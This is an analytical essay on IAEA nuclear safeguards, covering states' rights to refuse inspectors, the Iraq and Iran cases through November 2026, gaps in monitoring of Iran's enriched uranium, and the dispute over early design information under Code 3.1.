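The operator may conceal commercial secrets during a visit. The bigger difference from a special inspection is that a request to see a building is routine, and a state that refuses stands out.

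Some of the resistance came from states that nobody suspected, including several European Union countries. They objected that the plans were intrusive, put business secrets at risk and might cause constitutional problems if inspectors entered buildings that held no nuclear material. They also argued that only the more responsible states would sign, and that the new burdens would again fall on countries without nuclear weapons. Fischer replies that the agency needs the same powers in every state with a comprehensive agreement, because a right that seems excessive in one country may be essential in another. He concedes that the NPT discriminates, but says its parties accepted this when they joined.

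The Europeans' argument about who would sign had some merit, since the Additional Protocol is voluntary and many states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still lack one. The US Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that the most fundamental limit on better detection was how much more sovereignty states would give up.

The IAEA later claimed that if it had had the protocol's powers in 1991, Iraq could not have developed most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems fair for Tuwaitha, where refusing inspectors entry to a building would have raised questions. The claim is less convincing for Tarmiya or Rashdiya, because the agency would first have needed a reason to look there. The agency would also have had these powers only if Saddam Hussein had signed the protocol.

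### Did the agency already have the right?

A state's declaration is incorrect if it misstates the material it lists, and incomplete if it leaves material out. Iraq's declared fuel was all there, so the inspectors' checks on correctness had worked, but the inspectors had not been checking whether the declaration was complete.

Rockwood argues that the agency always had both the right and the duty to look for nuclear material that states had not reported. She relies on INFCIRC/153's reference to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspectors to the material that a state had reported. Later decisions, made before Programme 93+2 and the protocol, also support her reading. The Board and the General Conference asked for checks on the completeness of South Africa's inventory in September 1991, and the Board did the same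 for North Korea in February 1993.

Russia and some other states challenged this after 2012, during a dispute about how the agency plans its work. Some critics dismissed the Board's decisions as specific to particular countries, or as summaries by its chairman. Rockwood answers that comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board has even used chairman's summaries to deal with non-compliance. Others asked why anyone needed a protocol if the right already existed. In her view, the older agreements provide the right but few tools for using it, and the protocol adds more. Another objection was that inspectors may follow up signs of hidden material but may not look for them. In response, she recalls Blix's 1995 comparison with a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because it's easier to look there.

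I find her case persuasive as a reading of the text. Its weak point is that for two decades the agency behaved as though it had no such duty, and it still declines to vouch for completeness in states without the protocol. A shortage of tools explains that refusal fairly well, since it would be rash for the agency to certify what it can barely check. Its earlier behaviour is harder to reconcile with her case, although the agency could have had the duty and neglected it.

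Rockwood warns that if the critics' reading prevailed, a state without the protocol could stop the agency from investigating signs of undeclared material. Governments could then undo much of what they agreed after Iraq without refusing entry to any inspectors.

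## A state's right to refuse an inspector

A state can lawfully keep out a particular inspector. Before an inspector can work in a country, the IAEA must assign her to it by name, a step called designation, and the government must accept her. The government can later withdraw its acceptance (de-designation), and it doesn't have to give a reason for refusing an inspector or for withdrawing its acceptance.

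### The procedure of 1960 and 1961

The rules go back to an annex that the Board sent to the General Conference with the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960) and put into effect the following year. Under the annex, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Director General tells the state the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and certifies the inspector's qualifications. The state has 30 days to answer. It can object then or at any later time, and the Director General must then propose someone else. He may refer repeated refusals to the Board only if he thinks they would impede inspections.

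The Director General can therefore keep proposing names indefinitely, but he can't send anyone the state hasn't accepted. A state that turns down one person a year would probably never give him grounds for a referral to the Board. Even with good grounds, he might hesitate, because a referral turns a staffing problem into a dispute among governments. Under the annex, the Board decides what action would be "appropriate".

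Some Board members wanted states to have more influence. The 1960 memorandum records a proposal to let the inspected country, or any country that had made nuclear material or equipment available to the agency, insist on placing an inspector of its choice in the team. The Board put off the question, and a year later settled for approving the Director General's appointments to the inspectorate. As a result, a state can remove inspectors from the list of those who visit it but has no right to add any.

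### What happens if a state does not answer

The annex was only a guide for negotiators, but INFCIRC/153 made the state's consent a standard term of comprehensive agreements. Paragraph 9 requires the IAEA to "secure the consent of the State" to each designation, and paragraph 85 repeats the 30-day deadline. Sokolski (2025) sums up the arrangement as "inspectors are approved by the inspected" in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a slide presentation critical of the agency.

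The state faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The Director General may designate only people whom the state has accepted, so failing to reply has the same effect as refusing. The drafters did guard against delay when an agreement first enters into force. If the state and the agency can't agree on the list within 30 days, the agency designates inspectors temporarily so that the first inspections can begin.

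Under Article 11 of the Additional Protocol, the Director General notifies a state that the Board has approved an inspector, and she counts as designated unless the state rejects her within three months. The state can still refuse her later, but it can no longer block her by doing nothing. This also saves paperwork, because with about 275 inspectors and 138 states that have both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, explicit consent for everyone would take about 38,000 separate decisions.

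### The stricter rules for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets states refuse inspectors, but limits how they can use that right. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectorate in The Hague sends every state a list of inspectors, and a state that doesn't object to an inspector in writing within 30 days is considered to have accepted them.

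| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the state does not answer | Inspector not designated | Designated after three months | Designated after 30 days |
| When a later objection takes effect | At once | At once | After 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Allowed | Allowed | Cannot remove anyone named in the team |
| How many inspectors a state must accept | No minimum | No minimum | Enough for availability and rotation |
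| Visas | As quickly as possible | Within a month, valid for at least a year | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |

Together, the waiting period and the ban on late objections prevent a state from excluding an inspector shortly before an inspection. Suppose a state hears on 1 March that chemical inspectors may come in the middle of the month, and objects that day to the most experienced of them. Her designation lasts until the end of March, so if notice of the inspection arrives on 12 March and names her, the state has to let her in. Under INFCIRC/153, the same objection would prevent her from taking part.

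The convention still doesn't require a state to give reasons for refusing an inspector. A state that thinks ahead can refuse her when her name first appears on the list, long before any visit is planned.

### Visas and escorts

An inspector whom the state has accepted may still need a visa, which gives the government another chance to delay her. Roger Richter, an American who resigned from the IAEA's inspectorate in June 1981, pointed out that the visa requirement ruled out surprise visits, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi*. INFCIRC/153 requires only 24 hours' notice for some inspections, but that is of little use to an inspector who then waits three weeks for a visa. Multiple-entry visas largely solve the problem if the state issues them. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives states 48 hours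 from the application to issue a visa.

The 1961 annex also let the state choose where inspectors entered the country and how they travelled within it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the state choose entry points too, but inspectors must be able to reach any site from at least one of them within 12 hours.

All these texts allow state officials to escort inspectors once they arrive, provided the escorts don't delay or obstruct the work. Escorts can protect inspectors from accidents and the plant's secrets from theft, but they also hear every question and can report which records the inspectors wanted to see. An engineer who knows about missing material is unlikely to mention it in front of them. Under the chemical convention, inspectors interview staff in the presence of state officials, who may object to questions they consider irrelevant. The inspectors can record such refusals in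 their report, so the state has to consider how a refusal will look as well as what it would hide.

### Which inspectors went to Iraq

On 19 June 1981, twelve days after Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, Richter testified to the US Senate. His statement, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), said that states could veto inspectors from any country and regularly did. He gave no overall figures, but said that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Iraq had recently accepted a French inspector too, but he had not yet visited.

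Richter was in a position to know because he was the only American in the section that covered Iraq, although Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reported that he had never inspected the reactor himself. An appendix to the hearings, apparently written by US officials and checked with the IAEA, disputes several of his other claims, including that Iraq's agreement limited the agency to three inspections a year. It does not dispute his statement about nationalities, and it confirms that states accept inspectors individually.

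Richter was probably right about who went to Iraq, but his explanation is harder to confirm. He attributed the pattern to Iraq's veto, yet he named nobody whom Iraq had turned down. The agency may have stopped proposing Americans or West Germans because it expected Iraq to refuse them, in which case the veto kept them out without Iraq having to use it.

He also argued that an inspector whom Iraq had accepted would have to think about how an unfavorable report might affect his own country's relations with Iraq. The US officials replied that the agency's inspectors were motivated and geographically mixed enough to make collusion with a state "extremely unlikely". This is fair for the inspectorate as a whole, but it doesn't apply to Iraq, where two allied countries had supplied all the inspectors for five years.

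There is no sign that those inspectors misreported anything. The IAEA's *Inspection of Tamuz satisfactory* reports that two inspectors returned in November 1981 and found all 39 French fuel assemblies, which matched the results from before the bombing. The gaps that troubled Richter most, such as laboratories that inspectors had no right to enter, came from limits on routine safeguards that would also have applied to an American inspector. The choice of inspectors did more harm to the inspections' credibility than to their accuracy, because a clean report from Soviet and Hungarian nationals was unlikely to reassure Israel.

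Like Iraq, the United States has sorted inspectors by nationality. A section of the U.S. Code, *IAEA inspections and visits*, bars nationals of any country that the Secretary of State lists as supporting terrorism from entering the United States to inspect under its Additional Protocol or a related safeguards agreement. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so the rule can't be meant to hide a bomb programme. The rule is public, so the agency can know in advance whom not to propose.

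### Refusing seven inspectors out of 100

The number of inspectors a state refuses can be a poor measure of the damage. Suppose the agency has designated 100 inspectors for a state with a large enrichment plant, and 20 of them know enrichment well. The state withdraws its acceptance of 7.

| Whom the state refuses | Inspectors left | Enrichment specialists left |
|---|---|---|
| Seven chosen at random | 93 | 18 or 19 on average |
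| Seven enrichment specialists | 93 | 13 |

The headcount falls by 7% in both cases, but in the second the agency loses 35% of its enrichment specialists for that country, going from 20 to 13. If each visit needs two of them, the number of possible pairs drops from 190 to 78. If the plant also needs 200 days of specialist work a year, each specialist's share rises from ten days to more than 15, nearly a third of the 50 days that an average inspector spends in the field.

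Seven names drawn at random would all be specialists only about once in 200,000 tries, so such a list would look deliberate. But the state could also exclude most of the specialists by refusing two or three nationalities, because few countries enrich uranium and people who know the work well are likely to come from those few. It could then say, perhaps sincerely, that it objects to hostile governments. Insisting on inspectors who speak the local language might have a similar effect.

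A rule based only on the number of inspectors wouldn't cover a state that refuses seven out of 100, since the remaining 93 are plenty for rotation. The Chemical Weapons Convention might cover it, because its Director-General must also refer refusals that "otherwise" hamper the inspectorate's work. The IAEA's rule on repeated refusals that impede inspections could apply too, but the Director General would have to convince the Board that losing those seven had impeded inspections.

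The agency could propose seven new specialists. They might be just as competent, but they would not know the plant, and a count of specialists does not measure that knowledge. An inspector who has inspected the plant for six years may notice a new pipe that a newcomer would assume had always been there.

### Would narrower rules be enough?

Richter's own conduct shows why a state might worry about spying. A year before the hearing, while still on the agency's staff, he had written a report about Osirak for the US mission to the IAEA. He described it as his personal views and some information. The committee's chairman read him the confidentiality rule in Article VII.F of the Statute. Richter feared that Iraq wanted a bomb, and later events showed that it did. Even so, few governments would willingly admit an inspector who might report what he learned to a rival's diplomats.

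The right of refusal also helps persuade states to let inspectors in. The US officials who answered Richter said it had been important in getting states to accept safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the IAEA took samples at North Korean plants that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit. It also noted that people don't generally see the agency as serving any one state. North Korea might have been less willing to let the IAEA in if it had had no say over which inspectors came.

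Neither argument requires an unlimited right to refuse inspectors. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors also visit military sites, and accepted its waiting period and its ban on late objections. This makes it hard to claim that states would never accept such terms for nuclear inspectors, though it isn't conclusive, because nuclear secrets may be more sensitive than chemical ones.

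A better rule for the IAEA could start from those terms and add protection for expertise. The state could refuse a handful of inspectors without explanation, as lawyers in some courts can with jurors. This would let it refuse a suspected spy without revealing its sources. It would have to explain any further refusals to the Director General in confidence. A refusal of a specialist would take effect only once the state had accepted someone with the same skills. In the invented example, the state could still remove all seven enrichment specialists, but it would have to accept seven others first.

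These rules would expose the state to some risk, because a real spy might stay on the list for another month or more and might make one last visit. Escorts and the state's ability to shield sensitive equipment from view reduce that risk. The rules would also let a state refuse nationals of hostile countries, but not every specialist from one such country at once. That limit seems reasonable, because inspectors drawn only from friendly countries can't do much to reassure the state's adversaries.

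Getting the rules adopted would be harder than writing them, because the right of refusal is part of each state's safeguards agreement and the agency can't change an agreement alone. Even under better rules, a government could still turn an inspector away at the airport, but it would be breaking its agreement, whereas today it often has the right to refuse her. When Iran objected in 2010 to two inspectors who had recently worked there, Director General Yukiya Amano told the Board that he had learned of the decision "with great regret", as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*.

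## Iran's removal of inspectors and monitoring equipment

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. Over the past 20 years it has turned away inspectors, removed cameras and, since June 2025, closed most of its nuclear sites to the IAEA. It had a legal right to refuse the inspectors and a fair case for removing many of the cameras. The agency says Iran has no right to close the sites.

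### Refusals since 2006

| Date | What Iran did | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Had Chris Charlier, the Belgian who led the inspections in Iran, taken off the work | The dispute over Iran's return to enrichment |
| January 2007 | Refused 38 inspectors | The first UN sanctions on its nuclear programme, a month earlier |
| June 2010 | Refused two inspectors | Their report on a laboratory in Tehran; new UN sanctions that month |
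| September 2023 | Withdrew its acceptance of several enrichment experts, soon after removing another | Western criticism at the Board |

Each refusal came during a dispute with the Board or the Security Council, which suggests that Iran was responding to governments when it refused inspectors. The agency coped with the early refusals and said in 2007 that it still had enough inspectors designated for Iran.

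In 2010 Iran at least objected to the inspectors' work, specifically their report that equipment was missing from the laboratory. Iran called the report false, but the agency stood by both inspectors. If they were right, Iran had punished them for an accurate finding, and their colleagues could conclude that an unwelcome report might end their own work in the country. That autumn Amano complained that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew its plants were hampering inspections.

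Iran removed far fewer inspectors in 2023 than in 2007, but the 2023 removals did more damage. Diplomats told reporters that Iran had removed eight inspectors, all French or German. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, put the loss at about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors designated for Iran. If both figures are right, the group had about 24 members. France and Germany both have enrichment plants, so refusing inspectors by nationality also removed specialists, much as in the invented case of seven inspectors out of 100.

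Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but he called its effect "direct and severe" and its scale disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States and three European countries of misusing the Board for political ends, according to the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza. The ministry also described Iran's dealings with the agency as positive and constructive.

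Iran had the right to remove the inspectors, and Grossi didn't deny it. But Iran defended the removal by criticizing how the inspectors' governments had behaved at the Board, which the inspectors didn't control. By removing them to punish France and Germany, Iran treated international staff as national delegates, contrary to the IAEA Statute.

Iran later hinted at a compromise. In November 2023 it told the agency that it was exploring ways to meet Grossi's request for a reversal. A year later Grossi went to Tehran and visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, according to his statement to the Board (IAEA, 2024). Around that visit Iran agreed to *consider* accepting four more experienced inspectors, which was far less than taking back those it had removed. By November 2026 its position had hardened. Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran would reconsider admitting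 inspectors it had already accepted, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah.

### Building and losing continuity of knowledge

A refused inspector can have a successor, but a gap in the record of where material and equipment are can be permanent. Building that record for a store of enriched uranium takes several steps:

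1. Inspectors weigh the cylinders and measure their contents, which gives a starting figure.
2. They seal the cylinders or the door, and point a camera at the store.
3. On the next visit they check that the seals are intact, collect the recordings and compare every movement with the operator's books.
4. If everything agrees, they carry the old figure forward, adjusted for the recorded movements.

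Each figure depends on the one before it, so a gap makes all later figures less reliable. After a broken seal or a blank recording, inspectors can weigh the cylinders again to find out how much uranium is there now, and compare that with the last figure they trusted. If some is missing, they have to rely on the operator's explanation.

A gap in monitoring is harder to repair when it concerns centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If a workshop made 500 centrifuge rotors while nobody was watching and showed inspectors only 400, the inspectors would have no earlier total to compare against and could not tell that 100 were missing.

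The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges in two stages. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The agency's cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if the sanctions ended. At that point the agency could still hope to use the recordings later to reconstruct what had happened.

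In June 2022, after the Board criticised it, Iran had 27 cameras removed. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would lose track of the work they had monitored. Releasing the older recordings could no longer close the gap, because the removed cameras were no longer recording. In 2023 the agency got a few cameras back into workshops at Isfahan, but again could not see the recordings. In its 4 June report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA said it could provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran now has, and attributed this to its loss of access to the workshops in February 2021.

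### Which monitoring Iran was bound to accept

Many of these measures came from the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran could abandon those with some justification. The others came from its safeguards agreement, and Iran had no such justification for abandoning them.

| Monitoring | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, seals and cameras covering declared nuclear material | Safeguards agreement | Continued until the attacks of June 2025 |
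| Visits to places outside declared facilities | Additional Protocol, which Iran applied without ratifying it | Ended in February 2021 |
| Visits to centrifuge workshops | 2015 deal | Ended in February 2021 |
| Cameras in centrifuge workshops | 2015 deal | Iran withheld recordings from February 2021 and had the cameras removed in June 2022 |
| Devices that measured enrichment levels continuously | 2015 deal | Removed in June 2022 |

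More than 40 cameras used under Iran's safeguards agreement stayed in place in 2022. Iran had made a similar distinction in January 2006, when it had agency seals removed from enrichment equipment at Natanz. The agency had used those seals to verify a suspension of enrichment that Iran had promised to European governments.

Iran's mission in Vienna defended the 2021 decision in a note reproduced in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors*. The mission called the extra measures voluntary and argued that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal allowed Iran to stop meeting its commitments once the United States had left and the Europeans had failed to make up for its withdrawal. It also argued that the agency should not have discussed the centrifuge workshops in its reports on the safeguards agreement.

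Iran has a good case on the workshops, because the comprehensive agreement covers nuclear material and making a rotor involves none. The Additional Protocol would have given inspectors separate access to such places, but Iran has never brought it into force. Iran's case is weaker on modified Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new facilities early. Iran stopped applying it in the same month, but the agency regards it as binding.

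A correct legal position did not reduce the agency's loss. Its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges depended on a political agreement, and after the United States withdrew, inspectors lost their access even though they had not caused the breach.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the Cairo agreement

Before June 2025 the agency inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 13 June, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States bombed three facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency stopped inspections as soon as the attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

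The agency itself decided on the first break in access, though two of its member states had forced that decision. Iran's own role in shutting out inspectors is clearer from 2 July, when its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In a note published in Mehr News Agency's *Iran mission to IAEA issues explanation after agreement*, Iran's mission called the law "a legitimate and rational response" to aggression and described the interruption of monitoring as a "lull". That November, Iran told the agency that cooperation under the new arrangements depended on Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

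On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo. It set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities, damaged or not, and for the report Iran owed on the damaged ones. Grossi maintained that these procedures took account of Iran's concerns and still complied with the safeguards agreement.

The agreement worked only in part. Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in the capital, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In November they also went to Isfahan. But they reached none of the damaged sites, and Iran delivered no report on them. European governments had brought back UN sanctions at the end of September, and Iran declared the agreement void. On 20 November, after the Board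 passed another resolution, Iran formally terminated the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation with the agency.

Iran ended an arrangement with the Secretariat because of what governments had done. Grossi could negotiate procedures with Tehran, but he had no authority to promise that the Europeans would hold back on sanctions or that the Board would not vote. When a state makes inspections depend on such decisions, the inspectorate cannot meet its conditions.

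### War in 2026

On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. It again asked for access to verify the material. Iran replied that the complex had suffered illegal attacks.

Another request concerned the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran first told the agency about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the Israeli strikes began, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, and they have never seen the plant. The agency still doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. On 18 February the agency offered to start by examining the design information at the Iranian nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran. This would not have required anyone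 to enter a damaged building, but Iran did not arrange it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its work there for a second time. Inspectors returned on 1–3 June, but only to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Grossi told reporters that week that Tehran decided which sites inspectors could see, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*. A few days later he said that "the channel of communication is broken", according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Urges Iran to Re-engage as Nuclear Inspections Remain Suspended*.

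On 17 June President Trump and President Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that foresaw a final deal in which Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted under IAEA supervision. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. The agency continued to announce inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and a Tehran laboratory, but Iran continued to deny access.

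According to the agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, inspectors did routine work at Bushehr in September and October, including a count of the nuclear material there, but had no access anywhere else. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian version of the report. On 27 October, Grossi told the Security Council that reviving parts of the Cairo agreement might help with the damaged sites. Iran answered on 3 November that American threats had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. On 15 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out visits to damaged facilities until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper.

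### What 440.9 kilograms amounts to

The most worrying material is uranium enriched up to 60%. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran had provided and the plants' past operating records.

At 60%, the uranium-235 in this stock comes to

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg.

At 25 kg to a significant quantity, that makes

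265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

This figure is slightly high if some of the uranium falls short of 60%. Leaving out the unverified 8 kg lowers it only to 10.4. Grossi told the Associated Press in 2025 that Iran could build as many as 10 bombs if it decided to, but added that this did not mean it had any. Iran would probably need to enrich the uranium further first, to about 90%, but it has already done most of the work needed to reach that level.

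Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichments in the same chemical form, uranium hexafluoride, and the agency can't locate that either. It weighs nearly 20 times as much as the 60% stock. But even if all of it were at the top of its enrichment range, it would contain only about 386 kg of uranium-235. That is about five significant quantities, at the 75 kg that applies below 20% enrichment. The 60% stock amounts to about twice as many significant quantities and is easier to hide. As a solid, all 440.9 kg would take up well under a cubic metre, not counting the cylinders. A satellite image of a lorry at a tunnel entrance doesn't show what the lorry is carrying.

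By November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it aims to check every month. That doesn't prove that Iran has moved or used any of the uranium, and Grossi said in October that he saw no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants.

Even full access tomorrow might not let inspectors account for all the uranium. Iran could, for example, declare 400 kg and say that the other 40.9 kg escaped when a bomb burst some cylinders. Inspectors could weigh the 400 kg and search the rubble for traces of the rest. But contamination from a burst cylinder might look much the same whether it had held 40 kg or 10, and the 30 kg between those two figures would contain 18 kg of uranium-235, nearly three-quarters of a significant quantity. The longer the gap in monitoring lasts, the more the agency will have to rely on Iran's explanation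 for any difference.

### Must a state under attack admit inspectors?

Iran insists that it has not suspended its safeguards obligations. Its mission wrote in a November 2026 note, carried by the state broadcaster IRIB, that Iran cannot carry them out normally while the threat of attack lasts. Najafi claims that Iran has a right to suspend them but has chosen not to.

Iran's argument is partly legal. Comprehensive agreements contain no procedure for inspections in wartime. In a note that the Iranian newspaper Kayhan reported in September, Iran cites the records of the committee that drafted INFCIRC/153. It says the committee accepted that war would halt inspections in practice, even if an agreement formally stayed in force. Iran also points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors because of the danger, and asks how the agency can then expect Iran to carry on as usual.

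This is a good answer to anyone who blames Iran for the lack of inspections in June 2025 or March 2026, but it explains less about the periods in between. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, so by then the agency considered parts of the country safe enough. Bushehr provides even stronger evidence, because inspectors worked there in June 2026 even though Iran had reported four attacks on the site that March and April, and satellite images had shown damage about 350 metres from the reactor. By the agency's count, the June 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, but in 2026 Iran let inspectors into only the Bushehr units.

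Iran can reply that Bushehr is different because its fuel is Russian and its location is no secret. Elsewhere, Iran fears that the United States, which sits on the Board, would learn from inspectors where the uranium is and bomb it. This is a serious objection, stronger than the one about danger to inspectors, and the threat remains. American aircraft struck a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But the fear applies mainly to hidden material. It gives little reason to keep inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor, whose location is public and which they visited in 2025.

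The agency answers that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its agreement. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and says it will consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security. But it still insists on the special report on the damaged sites and their material, which Article 68 of Iran's agreement requires "without delay". Iran contends that this article, written for unusual incidents, doesn't cover attacks on such a scale. That reading is hard to accept, because a state has more to report after a bombing than after a small accident. Iran has a better case for keeping the location of the stock secret than for saying nothing about what survived.

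Western governments go further than the agency's offer of gradual steps. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical reason prevented access to the damaged sites, a judgement they attributed to Grossi. It carries less weight in Tehran because the United States bombed the sites and is threatening to do so again.

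Iran has added a condition through its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, who said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), an update of 29 November. Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and on the first day of the strikes he reminded the Board that the General Conference had called such attacks violations of international law. But he has not condemned the attackers in the terms Iran wants.

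Iran's complaint has some force. The IAEA criticises Iran by name but criticises attacks on Iran only in general terms, which can make it look afraid of its most powerful members. Yet if Grossi condemned the United States to get his inspectors into Fordow, he would be letting a state under inspection decide what he says, and the next government to bar inspectors could ask for a statement too. Iran could test the agency's good faith in ways that are easier for both sides, by reopening the Tehran reactor to inspectors or by accepting the meeting in Tehran about the Isfahan plant's design.

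## Early design information and Iran's return to the older rule

Iran has not shown the IAEA the design of its newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and disputes how early it had to report the plant. Code 3.1 of a state's Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules it agrees with the agency, sets the deadline for reporting a new facility. Code 3.1 has two versions, and Iran and the agency disagree about which one Iran has to follow.

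### Why inspectors want the plans early

A plant is easiest to check while it is being built. Inspectors can follow a pipe along an open wall, compare it with the drawings and ask about a branch that the drawings don't show. Once the builders have poured the concrete and closed the ceilings, such a branch is much harder to find. Early drawings also let the agency work out where to measure material and mount cameras while the builders can still leave room for cables, which is cheaper than drilling through finished walls.

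An early deadline also makes it harder for a state to explain away a secret building site. Suppose satellite images lead inspectors to a half-built enrichment plant that the state has never mentioned. The state is in breach if it had to report the plant when it decided to build it. But if the report is due only shortly before uranium arrives, the state can say it was going to report the plant later, and nobody can prove otherwise. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The late deadline still applied to Iran, so it could maintain that its report was not yet due.

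### A plant that takes six years to build

The original Code 3.1 normally required design information at least 180 days before a facility was due to receive its first nuclear material. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Board asked states to accept a modified version. Under this version, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. It must then add detail as the project advances.

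Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2027 to build an enrichment plant, and expects the first uranium to arrive six years later.

| Date | Stage | Due under the modified version | Due under the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Decision to build | First design information | Nothing |
| 2028 | Preliminary design | More detail | Nothing |
| 2029 to 2031 | Construction | Updates as the design develops | Nothing |
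| 5 July 2032 | Commissioning | Further updates | Design information |
| 1 January 2033 | First uranium arrives | | |

Under the original version, the state can lawfully keep the plant secret for five and a half of the six years. It may be able to do so for even longer, because the deadline depends on the state's own schedule. If the state postpones the delivery of uranium by a year, it can keep the plant secret for another year and finish building all of it in the meantime.

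The modified version requires a state to report a plant years before completion to an agency whose members may include its enemies. Safeguards agreements let the state keep its most sensitive drawings at home and show them to inspectors there, but this does not hide the site. A country that expects to be bombed therefore has a real objection to early notice, though the objection is much weaker for a power reactor, which is too big to hide.

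### Iran's changes of course

Iran accepted the modified version in 2003, while the agency was investigating Natanz. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the agency that it was suspending the modified version and returning to the original 1976 text. The agency replied that Iran could not do this on its own and asked it to reconsider.

The dispute became much more serious in September 2009. On 21 September Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, which turned out to be inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret for years. Iran said that it wanted a reserve plant in case of a military attack and that it expected the plant to start operating in 2011.

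Iran reported Fordow more than a year early under the original version but about two years late under the modified one, even if it decided to build in the second half of 2007, as it said. The agency had satellite images of construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. These don't prove when Iran decided to put centrifuges there, since a tunnel can have many uses. But if Iran decided before March 2007, it broke the modified version while it still accepted that version, and the argument about suspension would not help it.

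Iran returned to the modified version in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, and stopped applying it again on 23 February 2021. Iran had listed the measures it was about to end in a letter sent eight days earlier, reproduced in UN Security Council (2021). The letter called them all "voluntary transparency measures", but it also described the modified version as part of the Subsidiary Arrangements to Iran's safeguards agreement, and the agency bases its legal case on that description.

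### A plant without an address

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. A year later, the agency wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) that it did not know the plant's "precise whereabouts". The agency nevertheless lists the plant under Isfahan among Iran's 22 declared facilities. Iran says the plant was also attacked, but the agency cannot check this without knowing where the plant is.

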